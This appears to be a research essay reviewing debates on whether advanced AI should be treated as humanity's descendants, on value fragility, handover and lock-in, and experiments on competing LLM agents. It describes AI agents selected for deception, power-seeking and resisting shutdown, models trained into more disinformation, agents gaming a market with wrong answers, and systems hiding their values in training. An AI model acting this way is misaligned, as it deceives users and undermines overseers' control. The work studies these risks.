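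The argument gives some reason to expect that human descendants will differ from us, but it doesn't show that they will differ as much as AI systems could. One reader of the 2012 comment remarked, half jokingly, that generations have disagreed about which god to believe in and which enemies to kill, but not about whether to turn the earth and everyone on it into computer hardware.

### What counts as a descendant

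In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson insists that he means "descendants" literally when he applies the word to AI. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals living alongside them, even similar ones, and to indulge their descendants, even different ones. Advanced AI systems don't exist yet, so he thinks people should treat them as descendants rather than rivals.

Hanson defines a descendant as any later thing that resembles an earlier thing because the earlier thing caused it, and that tends to cause more things like itself. Children fit this definition, as do a stranger who picks up someone's habits and a novel inspired by another novel. Hanson accepts that a pebble knocked along by another pebble is technically a descendant, though a poor one, because it inherits little and its lineage soon ends.

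Someone had replied to the 2012 comment that a computer virus or a nuclear weapon could also be called our "child", but nobody would treat it like one. Hanson now agrees that a virus is a descendant, so the word alone doesn't determine how people should treat AI. He therefore adds that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely whatever the future is like. But people who think AI might kill everyone think it might do enormous harm to our other descendants, so calling it a descendant doesn't answer them.

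His essay in Quillette relies more on what AI systems inherit. He defines "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of a person and their descendants, and says that human genes in this sense have been mostly cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI systems tendencies towards laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, so on this definition the systems carry our genes.

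Hanson compares people who would stop AI to people who would ban leaving Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stay. He thinks both groups treat their own descendants as enemies before those descendants exist. But he makes an exception for people who expect their personal descendants to be badly suited to space. Almost every parent is in that position with AI, because their grandchildren will be human and will have to compete with machines.

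Several readers complained that Hanson never explains why anyone should care about descendants in his broad sense. Parents love particular children, and many people care about humanity because humans share a way of experiencing the world. Neither attachment automatically extends to everything that inherits human culture.

### The charge of prejudice

In September 2026 Hanson accused people who fear AI of "othering" it, meaning that they treat it as a natural barbarian that understands only force. He points out that defenders of American slavery wrongly claimed that freed slaves would kill everyone. He would rather treat AI systems like children, who need discipline when young but whose parents eventually set them free. He also warns that people treated as barbarians may start to behave that way, at least for a time.

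Carlsmith reconstructs the charge that fearing AI is prejudice in three steps: first, people fear future AI systems more than future humans because they think the systems are more likely to murder, steal or overthrow governments, and more likely to make the future worthless; second, neither belief is true; third, the extra fear is therefore just partiality towards one's own group. The charge depends on the second step, because fearing a neighbour who really does want to kill your children is not prejudice. Carlsmith also notes that the people most worried about AI are usually willing to care about a happy or suffering mind made of silicon.

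The comparison with slavery is a good warning against trusting one's fears, but it is weak evidence about AI. Slaveholders had every opportunity to learn that the people they enslaved wanted ordinary human things, and they entrusted their own children's upbringing to enslaved women. Nobody knows nearly as much about what a very capable AI system would want.

A commenter thinks Carlsmith missed part of the criticism, which is that his side imagines all AI systems acting together. Clever people could in principle unite and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. AI systems might be equally divided, and a system that tried to recruit others for a revolt would risk one of them reporting it. This makes a coordinated takeover less likely, but it is less reassuring about slower losses. Rivals can divide up a weaker party's possessions without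 becoming friends, as the European powers did with most of Africa in the late nineteenth century.

### Thirteen conversations and a poll

Hanson has recorded 13 conversations with people who worry about AI. Most of them accepted that human-level AI systems would be descendants. Most also accepted that human descendants would usually become more powerful than their ancestors, win conflicts with them and change their values. Yet most objected to AI systems doing the same, and gave three main reasons.

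Some doubted that AI systems would be conscious, because they would be made of different materials than people are. Hanson replies in *AI is Acceleration* that nobody knows much about which physical systems are conscious, so people have always taken some risk when they changed their food or tools. This is true, but someone who changes her diet keeps the kind of brain she knows is conscious. Replacing everybody with machines would be a much larger risk, because all future experience would depend on a guess that the machines are conscious.

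Others expected the values of AI systems to change much further than human values, because slow-changing DNA encodes some of what humans care about. Hanson thinks they misunderstand human nature, since culture gave us most of the values we cherish. He may be right about most values, but those that come from DNA could still be important if they include the attachment that stops people from killing their parents. He adds that people who make this objection should mind AI systems less if the systems have core values that are harder to change, and they probably would, provided they liked those values.

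The remaining objection was that AI would change society too fast. Hanson tested this with a poll on the social network X about a technology that would make social change ten times faster among human descendants, by producing adults in two years instead of twenty. Only about 14% of respondents said they would mind. He concludes that people who complain about the speed of change really object because they believe flesh-and-blood humans are special.

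The poll is too weak to support that conclusion. People who answer Hanson's polls mostly follow Hanson, so they aren't a sample of the public. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* quotes a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults, of whom 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. If both figures held for the same population, at least 32% would be concerned about extinction by AI and not mind faster human change. Those people wouldn't be contradicting themselves, because being killed is different from living among children who grow up quickly.

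The question also asks people to imagine two things at once, and respondents may have pictured convenient parenting without thinking about morals changing ten times as fast. Shorter childhoods might not speed up moral change that much, since each generation could change less. A better survey would give random samples of the public the same story and vary only whether the descendants were human. In both versions, values would change in the same way and at the same speed, and everyone now alive would be kept safe. If people objected to the machines much more often, Hanson would have good evidence of partiality, though he would still have to argue that the partiality was a mistake.

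### Where AI systems may differ from children

Hanson expects developers to make AI systems think and act roughly like humans, so that they fit into human jobs. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from there to the claim that they will have human values. An AI system could do a human job well without sharing human values, just as a spy may be the most conscientious clerk in a foreign ministry because her cover depends on doing the job well.

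Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is probably the best-known of those who expect AI to kill everyone. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* quotes his explanation of why training might go wrong in this way. Training tends to correct a system's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a system with the wrong aims can do well in every case its trainers check, so nothing corrects its aims. Hanson can partly reply that AI systems learn from a vast record of human writing and may pick up human values from it much as children pick them up from adults. Good behaviour at work is some evidence that this has happened, but a system hiding different values could behave the same way.

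Hanson also relies on law. In his default future, people outcompeted by machines might retire on their investments, although he says this is far from assured. Carlsmith doubts that laws against murder and theft would restrain AI systems if they held most of the hard power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how legal protection could fail without an AI revolt. They argue that states and economies have served people reasonably well because they needed people to work and take part. A government that raises most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Companies that gain from replacing workers can also spend their profits on changing the law and public opinion. The old laws might remain for a while, but fewer powerful people or systems would have an interest in enforcing them.

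Values can also change without anyone being killed. A grandmother may dislike almost everything her grandchildren believe and still die peacefully at ninety. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson says that descendants have usually won conflicts with their ancestors, but rarely by exterminating them. He argues that critics must therefore believe human descendants would remain far less likely than AIs to kill their elders, even if culture changed as fast as he expects, and he asks how sure they are of that. They can't be certain, but it seems a reasonable bet, because humans have always needed their parents' care and feuds between generations have almost never ended in mass murder.

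But Hanson may be right that ordinary human change would eventually produce descendants whose world was worthless by our standards, even after we had reflected on it. Carlsmith answers that, in that case, people who care about the future would have a reason to control human value change too. Hanson's comparison shows only that human and AI value change deserve similar treatment, and someone could treat them similarly by worrying about both. To justify leaving AI alone, he has to argue that control is impossible or more dangerous than the change it would prevent. His fear of concentrated power supports this better than calling AIs "descendants" does.

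Developers also can't avoid choosing. A reply to his 2012 comment describes two possible ways of building AI, one that would produce systems friendly to humans and one that would produce unfriendly ones. If choosing the friendly design is brainwashing, choosing the unfriendly one is equally so, and developers who pick a design without considering what it will produce are still making a choice. The unfriendly design isn't more respectful just because it may be easier to build.

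### Value fragility

Whether this is urgent depends partly on how close an AI system's values need to be to ours. Yudkowsky believes they must be very close. He claims a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth", because human value has several parts and losing just one could ruin the rest. If a system cared about everything people do except novelty, it might replay one perfect experience forever. If it didn't care about contact with reality, it might put everyone into pleasant simulations. If it didn't care about consciousness, it might build a flourishing civilization with nobody to enjoy it.

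A small calculation shows when this would be true. Suppose an AI system has three units of resources to divide among happiness, novelty and contact with reality. The table compares a future whose value is the product of these goods, so that each is worthless without the others, with one whose value is their sum.

| The system's mistake | Units spent on each | Value kept if goods multiply | Value kept if goods add |
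|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Slightly overrates happiness | 1.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 97% | 100% |
| Ignores novelty | 1.5, 0, 1.5 | 0% | 100% |

Getting the weights on different goods slightly wrong loses very little value, and leaving out a good entirely is a disaster only if total value is the product of the goods, so that one missing good reduces it to zero. Katja Grace makes a related objection to Yudkowsky's examples. Someone could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but AI systems trained to draw faces almost never leave out the nose, so what matters is which mistakes training actually produces.

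A more general argument for fragility starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. Among wild foods, sweetness is a fairly good sign of nourishment. Among all the foods a chemist could make, the sweetest contain no nourishment, so someone who searched hard enough for sweetness would starve. This version of the law is called extremal Goodhart, because the measure fails at the extremes. Two goals can favor the same options in every familiar case but different ones when a powerful optimizer searches a much larger range of possibilities. In Carlsmith's rough statement of the argument, once a system has maximized a slightly wrong goal, the result should have about as much true value as a random arrangement of matter.

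The mistake could escape notice in the case of novelty, for example. In ordinary human life, happy people usually experience some novelty, so a system trained on such lives could seem to care about novelty when it cared only about happiness. Nobody would find out until the system had the power to produce happiness without novelty.

Carlsmith doesn't consider this a proof. The argument needs an explanation of when and why the two goals diverge, and it applies fully only to a system that optimizes one goal as hard as it can and that nobody can stop.

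### Distrusting other people

If the argument works, it applies to some humans as well as to AIs, which is more than Yudkowsky wants. Some of Carlsmith's friends think life in a pleasant simulation would be fine, and others don't mind endless repetition of the best experience. On Yudkowsky's account, acting on those values would destroy nearly everything worthwhile, so if the friends still held them after reflection, they would be about as dangerous to Carlsmith as a machine that makes paperclips.

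Ordinary moral theories that agree about everyday cases can also disagree sharply about extreme ones. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison to train lines that share a route through the city and then end in opposite suburbs. Nearly everyone agrees that giving to charity is good and robbing the poor is bad. But with unlimited power, a utilitarian might fill the universe with blissful drugged rats, while a religious believer might fill it with people singing hymns. Similarly, people who want as much happiness as possible and people who want only to prevent suffering can belong to the same clubs and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the first group would aim for bliss everywhere and the second might prefer an empty universe.

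Selfishness makes this worse. If Bob wants everything for himself and Sally wants everything for herself, they can have identical psychologies and still want incompatible futures.

The same reasoning applies even within one life. Someone may read a book, fall in love or have a stomach ache, and care about slightly different things afterwards. If small differences in values ruin everything, she can't trust the person she will be next week, and her only safe plan is to take over the universe before her values change. Carlsmith doesn't attribute this view to Yudkowsky, but he thinks the reasoning leads there unless something else limits it.

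This problem would be solved if humans agreed after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. The table suggests the more modest possibility that most people care about most of the same goods and differ mainly in how much weight they give each. If so, an ordinary stranger's ideal future might keep most of what you value. But Carlsmith has friends who would give up contact with reality altogether, so this isn't true of everyone.

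Carlsmith himself concludes that people get along mainly because nobody has unlimited power, and only partly because they share values. Courts, elections, rivals and locked doors constrain people, so they never find out what their neighbours would do with unlimited power. This makes the AI problem look more like a problem about the balance of power. The problem remains, because AI could upset that balance. Having many AI systems instead of one wouldn't help much if their only goals were to make staples, paperclips and thumbtacks. Carlsmith thinks people with good values need enough power to protect themselves, but don't need to rule everyone else.

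A commenter objected that if adding powerful beings with different values were bad for us, population growth would be bad for us too. Each person has a smaller share of power in a world of 8 billion than in one of 800 million, yet most people are better off. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks different values are always dangerous. But new people have never held nearly all the power while needing nothing from the old ones, as AI systems might. The commenter also agrees that AI systems could be dangerous if they were warlike, stayed outside our culture or formed a coalition against humans.

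### Can Hanson deplore drift and welcome AI?

Hanson wants people to accept AI descendants with very different values, but also warns that cultural drift is ruining the values we have.

*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* argues that people resist letting capitalism run more of human life but seem willing to let it run much of the world of AI, where competition could be strong enough to end cultural drift. People could prevent this if they loved AI so much that they protected it from capitalism, as they protect humans, or hated it so much that they forced it to stay aligned with human culture, which would stop it from developing more adaptive cultures of its own. *The End Of Culture* goes further and suggests that drift might end soon after AI systems have replaced humans throughout the economy.

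So Hanson is consistent if he cares most that cultures are adaptive, because drifting cultures die out, while AI cultures under strong competition might last. The simple model of drift partly supports him. In that model, the gap between a culture's norms and the norms that would suit its environment depends on how much changes per generation, not per year. AI generations could be very short, so a world that changed ten times as much each year might change no more per AI generation than ours does per human one. If selection were also stronger, AI cultures could stay well adapted.

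But people would still take about twenty years to grow up, so each human generation would see ten times as much change. If selection on human cultures was no stronger than before, the gap would be ten times wider. Human cultures would drift further than ever, even though AI cultures would avoid drift.

A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, since the obvious adaptation would be to do without humans. Another complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean different things. An AI system spreads if it makes money for its owner, which is not the same as helping human culture last or helping humans have children. These complaints seem right. When critics pressed him about drift, Hanson said he wanted to save things we value, including free inquiry and gender equality, but an AI economy under fierce competition would keep such things only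 if they were profitable.

His views on control have also shifted. In 2012 he was wary of anyone with enough power to decide what descendants would value. In *The End Of Culture* he wants societies to steer their cultures deliberately, and says the hardest part will be changing common values so that people care more about adaptation. He can reply that he would use markets and many separate groups instead of one central authority, which would be less dangerous. But changing what a whole society values is still value control, so he can no longer object to it in principle. He now disagrees with people who want aligned AI largely about what to aim for and who should do the aiming.

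### Accepting replacement

Hanson wants people to indulge AI systems as descendants. Others go further and would accept AI replacing humanity. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called attempts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), has said that "we should not resist succession".

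The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks attacks such views in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He divides their supporters into accelerationists, who want more intelligence and energy use in the universe, and utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. He quotes estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 5% of people who work in AI would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter, and about 10% because it will be morally better. These are one person's guesses, so they are mainly evidence that such people exist.

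The accelerationist argument is easy to answer, because the fact that something will spread doesn't make it good. Hendrycks is right to worry more about utilitarians, whose case is much better. If AI systems become conscious, their happiness presumably matters as much as ours. They might also be capable of far more happiness than we are, need fewer resources for it, and exist in much larger numbers. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such minds "super-beneficiaries" and argue that a world full of them would contain much more well-being than life as we know it.

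Human error is another reason to let AI decide. An essay from Forethought argues that if people hand over control, they should hand it to AI systems that think deeply about ethics and act on their conclusions, even where those differ greatly from current practice. Its author is very worried that AI might otherwise lock in the moral beliefs of twenty-first-century humans. Anyone who is glad that nobody locked in the moral beliefs of 1750 has reason to share this worry. The author also worries about amoral, profit-maximizing AI systems taking most of the world's resources, an outcome uncomfortably close to the economy that Hanson hopes will end drift.

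Neither proposal requires anyone to die. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Hendrycks compares this to living in a terrarium, but a ten-thousandth of the sun's output is about two billion times the power humanity now uses. The main difficulty is that humans would depend on much stronger neighbours to leave their share alone. Hendrycks similarly argues that nobody can control the outcome precisely enough to ensure both human survival and enormous AI happiness, and that some people who hope for both might accept a risk of extinction for the sake of the happiness.

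In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Hendrycks mostly assumes impartial concern must be wrong because he dislikes where it leads, though slaveholders also disliked where it led. They added that a utilitarian can want humans to survive, since AI systems might feel nothing or be miserable, and that an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't maximize happiness. Hendrycks prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, in which people should care about others according to how closely they are connected. One commenter objected that the paper setting it out gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

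Hendrycks has a better argument that doesn't depend on which moral theory is true. He imagines that the public votes to keep humans in charge, but a few utilitarians at an AI company think the vote was a mistake and release systems able to take over. They would be risking everyone else's lives because of a philosophical theory that most people reject. Even someone who finds the theory persuasive should doubt that a handful of employees have the right to do that.

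### Teslo on self-determination

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) is more interested in people who want humanity to survive. She reports that during three weeks in San Francisco she repeatedly met the view that a good outcome would be for a benevolent AI to take charge, which people there call "handover". Humans would live comfortably but no longer decide their civilization's direction. She quotes Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose "its own direction for itself and for humanity", provided people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish that, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

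No generation has steered history in any strong sense, and nobody chose farming or industry, but people have had a weaker kind of control that was worth having. British petitioners and Haitian rebels couldn't decide what the nineteenth century would be like, yet they could refuse to put up with slavery, and their refusal made a difference. People living under an AI that nobody could overrule would lose this weaker control. Defenders of handover can reply that people would be giving up something they never had, but that is true only of the stronger kind.

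Consent is a problem even if everyone alive approves. If every adult voted for a handover in 2030, people born in 2060 would live under it without having had a chance to reject it. Jefferson objected to permanent constitutions for the same reason. A handover that later generations could reverse would avoid most of the problem, but humans would have to keep enough power and skill to take back control.

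Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects handover on similar grounds. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, he compares it to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions. Even if they were right, he says, people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination in return. He distinguishes governing from doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he thinks letting AI do more is often worthwhile.

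The distinction is sensible, but a government could keep the final say on paper and still approve whatever its AI advisers recommend, because its officials no longer understand the questions. Mowshowitz suspects that most AI companies know people don't want a handover and have no workable alternative. The only alternative he knows of that is better than a handover is not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks humans could stay in control if they used aligned AI systems to monitor the others and kept the aligned ones ahead. As Mowshowitz points out, this would require limiting how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set such a limit or make competing developers obey it.

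## Experiments with AI agents in competition

Boaz Barak's plan to have aligned AI systems monitor the others works only if the monitors stay aligned while companies compete to build and sell them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition would instead favour AI agents that deceive people, seek power and make themselves hard to switch off.

Hendrycks thinks AI will meet the three conditions for natural selection: variation, retention and differential fitness. AI agents have different designs and instructions, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers drop those that do badly. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information spread at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. It will usually earn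 more, so more companies will copy it.

"Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", by Dan Hendrycks, presents an argument rather than an experimental result. It makes a good case that selection can act on AI agents, but a weaker one about which traits selection will favour. The philosopher Maarten Boudry describes AI as domesticated rather than feral, and farmers made dogs and sheep tamer through thousands of years of selection. Hendrycks could reply that farmers can see whether a dog bites, but companies often can't tell whether an AI agent is honest.

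### Agents that copy the winners

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on successive generations of AI agents. Twelve agents running the same language model start with 10 units each. In each round, half of them can give units to a partner, who receives twice the amount. No two agents meet twice, so an agent gains from giving only if later partners reward it. Donors see how the recipient behaved last time. After twelve rounds, the six agents with the most units survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own.

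Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times per model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. With GPT-4o, cooperation declined in all five runs. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash were mixed, and in some runs cooperation rose before collapsing. Letting agents spend units to punish others left the Claude groups with more units and the Gemini groups with fewer, because Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in fewer than 0.1%.

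The cause of this result is less clear. In terms of the Price equation, generosity could have spread because generous agents got richer, or because new agents wrote more generous strategies than the ones they had read. In six generations of Claude's best run, survivors had been more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of GPT-4o's best run. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out the second explanation.

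All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a related game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Simulated populations began with four agents of each type, and more successful types replaced the rest until only one was left. Aggressive strategies took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 33% expected by chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model, although the company's earlier GPT-4o had been the worst in the donor game.

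In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents did much worse in larger groups. They simulated 512 users who each chose one of three small recent models and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. Users then tended to copy others who earned more. In one game, agents could contribute to a fund that doubled the money and shared it equally. After 2,000 generations, 40% of users still told their agents to act for the group when agents played in groups of 4, but only 11% did in groups of 64. Total earnings in the large groups were only 4% of the way from the worst possible result to the best.

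The payoffs explain much of the difference. An agent that contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. A small group is also more likely to consist entirely of contributors, who then do well enough for others to copy them. Aggression may have done badly among Zúñiga Bolívar's agents because they met in pairs and could retaliate against a particular opponent.

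In this experiment, selection changed users' choices but not the models themselves. *CoopEval* (2026) similarly began with an equal mix of models and let the population shift towards the better performers. GPT-4o and Qwen-30B were among the models that eventually disappeared. A society's AI systems could therefore become more selfish as a group without any one system changing.

None of these games shows that an agent came to value cooperation or selfishness. Vallinder and Hughes told every agent that its goal was to finish with as many units as possible, so generosity was a means to that goal from the start. In the other two experiments, the models turned their strategies into fixed computer programs before play began.

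### A market with a control group

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, addressed the problem of separating selection from biased copying. They gave groups of twenty agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Agents earned 100 units for any answer. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. In a control group, the experimenters removed agents at random and copied others at random. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

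| Group | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose even in the control group, which had no selection, perhaps because Claude tends to make instructions more careful when it rewords them, although with ten runs the rise could be chance. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore not have come from competition. In the second market, selection outweighed any such tendency, and the agents finished 57 percentage points below the control group in accuracy.

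The second market favoured short answers. This also favoured wrong answers, even though the market never rewarded them, because agents get more sums right when they write out their working. One of the surviving instructions was "You are a silent calculator". No agent planned this, since the experimenters never told the agents about the payments or whether their answers were right.

This is the clearest support so far for part of Hendrycks's argument, because selection alone produced agents that made money while being nearly useless. But the result depended on a market that paid for any answer. A customer who checked the sums would have gone elsewhere, so the result applies best to work that buyers can't or don't check. Only the agents' behaviour changed, since the underlying model, with whatever values it has, was the same in round 25 as in round 1.

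### Training to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models themselves. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models that were already far from the best available. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages and, in one version, on the audience's reasons too. GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and news stories for deceptive or harmful content. The table shows the share of messages it flagged before and after the training that included reasons.

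| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, a rise from about 2 posts in 100 to about 5. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, so winning attention doesn't always require more lying.

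The models also became slightly more persuasive. In sales contests with the simulated customers, the trained Llama model beat its untrained version about 56% of the time. Real people also preferred its descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Training clearly caused the change, but it is less certain that competition did. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, and further training of any kind might make a model less likely to stick to the facts. Training another copy on messages picked at random would help settle this.

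Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring a change in values, because training altered the network and not just its instructions. But El and Zou measured only what the models wrote in the kinds of task they had trained for, and a model that exaggerates in sales pitches may be honest elsewhere. If it also began to lie in unrelated tasks where lying gained nothing, that would be better evidence of a change in values. This is plausible, because El and Zou cite work by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models trained on narrow, unsafe data became deceptive in other areas.

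### Drift that was there from the start

Values might also change through conversation, without winners or losers. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created 1,238 simulated people based on real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (putting security first) to self-expression. They held nearly 4,000 conversations on subjects such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers, and kept a memory of what they had discussed. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged which values they had expressed.

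On the strict measure, only 1.9% of characters drifted when GPT-4o played them, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B. Yet the final population differed greatly from the one Atif and colleagues had specified. About 10% of characters were meant to be both traditional and survival-minded, but the final share was 18% with GPT-4o, 37% with Gemini and 39% with Gemma. The share of characters with moderate positions on both scales fell from 20% to between 7% and 13%.

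Drift can't explain most of this. Even if every Gemma character that drifted had become traditional and survival-minded, that would account for only 6 of the 29 extra percentage points. Most of the distortion was there at the beginning. In their first two conversations, fewer than half of the characters expressed the values they were supposed to have. Anyone who compared only the intended and final populations would have blamed the conversations for changes that mostly came from the models' own tendencies.

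These figures are rough. The judge's agreement with human readers was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The drift rates may also be too low, because Atif and colleagues compared each character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. The study also measured how well a model plays an assigned character, so it is weak evidence about any values the model itself has.

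### Acquired preferences or inherent values

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that today's AI systems have only "acquired preferences" and no "inherent values". He thinks inherent values come from having to keep oneself alive. An organism dies unless it constantly finds food and repairs itself, and evolution has given it internal signals, such as pain and bitter tastes, that steer it away from danger. A language model does nothing to maintain itself, and it stops if the power fails. Users also select AI systems for usefulness, which he thinks makes the systems submissive rather than selfish. He concludes that they have no drive to dominate people.

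His description fits most of these experiments well. He points out that a model's network is normally frozen after training, so anything it learns later exists only as text. The donor game's strategies and the memories of Atif's characters were both text of this kind. His claim about usefulness is less well supported, because the agents that survived Pilgrim's second market were profitable but almost useless.

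Hendrycks defines selfishness by what an agent does, so Heylighen could be right about inherent values without refuting him. Hendrycks's examples include a liver fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow will eat them both. The fluke needs no ambition to do this, and an AI system that wants nothing might likewise spread in ways that harm people.

An acquired preference also doesn't have to remain a means to something else. People can come to value thrift for its own sake, for example. Heylighen could answer that people already have bodies, whose needs make habits like thrift matter to them. But that explains where human values come from, and doesn't show that values can't arise in another way.

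Heylighen would find it hard to explain an AI agent that protected its own money or computing power across many unrelated tasks when this gained its user nothing, especially if it found new ways to do so after its instructions were rewritten. A single case of an AI system resisting shutdown wouldn't be enough evidence against him, since the system might be following its user's goal or imitating stories about robots. Behavior that persists after its incentive is removed wouldn't be enough either. If Pilgrim and colleagues had stopped charging for tokens, their silent calculators would probably have stayed silent, because their instructions still told them to.

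## Institutions that could fix values permanently

Written instructions like those of the silent calculators don't fade as memories and customs do, and a government could exploit this on purpose. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, would let an institution pursue one chosen set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

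They define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, after which only a few outcomes remain likely. A society can therefore keep changing after a lock-in. If the United States came to dominate the world by building superintelligence before China did, its government might change many times, but the distant future could still differ from the one a Chinese victory would have produced. MacAskill accepts this definition, although according to a note in *Better Futures*, his Forethought essay series on improving the long-term future, the term has confused readers of his drafts. He uses it only as shorthand for large, lasting effects of events that could have gone otherwise.

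### Storing a goal and enforcing it

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, MacAskill summarizes how a government or alliance that dominates the world could try to keep a constitution forever. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then store the whole trained network along with the text. Computers can copy the network exactly because it is a long list of numbers, so the founders' reading of the constitution can survive along with its words.

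Copying protects the network from accidents. Suppose the government keeps nine copies in different places, each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and engineers replace the lost ones every January. The chance of losing all nine in the same year is $0.01^9$, or one in a billion billion. Over a billion years, the total risk is about one in a billion. Engineers can also detect a damaged copy by comparing it with the others. But the calculation assumes that the losses are independent, so it doesn't cover an attack by a rebel general, who could probably reach all the copies if he could reach one.

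The government then gives the AGI the power to enforce the constitution. The AGI might run the country itself, or every police and military robot might obey the constitution and refer doubtful cases to the AGI. These machines would also watch for anyone building armed machines that don't obey the constitution. Because the enforcing systems keep learning, engineers would sometimes restart a stored copy of the original AGI to check that the others still had their original goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

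Outside threats are not a problem in this example because it begins with a power that has no serious rivals. Two countries could bind each other in the same way with a treaty, but each would have to inspect the other's AI systems well enough to be sure those systems would enforce the treaty.

Interpretation is the weakest step. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give an AI system exactly the goal its makers intend, and a government that got the goal slightly wrong would preserve the mistake. Even a well-made original would face cases its makers never imagined. Suppose the constitution protects "persons", and 10,000 years later a court has to decide whether two minds that share half their memories count as one person or two. Someone would have to explain such minds to the original, and its values may change as it learns from the explanation. Engineers could keep its values the same by deleting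 it after each case and starting a fresh copy for the next, but whoever writes the explanation could still influence the ruling. The German courts changed what "human dignity" required without changing the words, and a clever enough explanation might likewise change how the original applies the word "persons" without changing its values.

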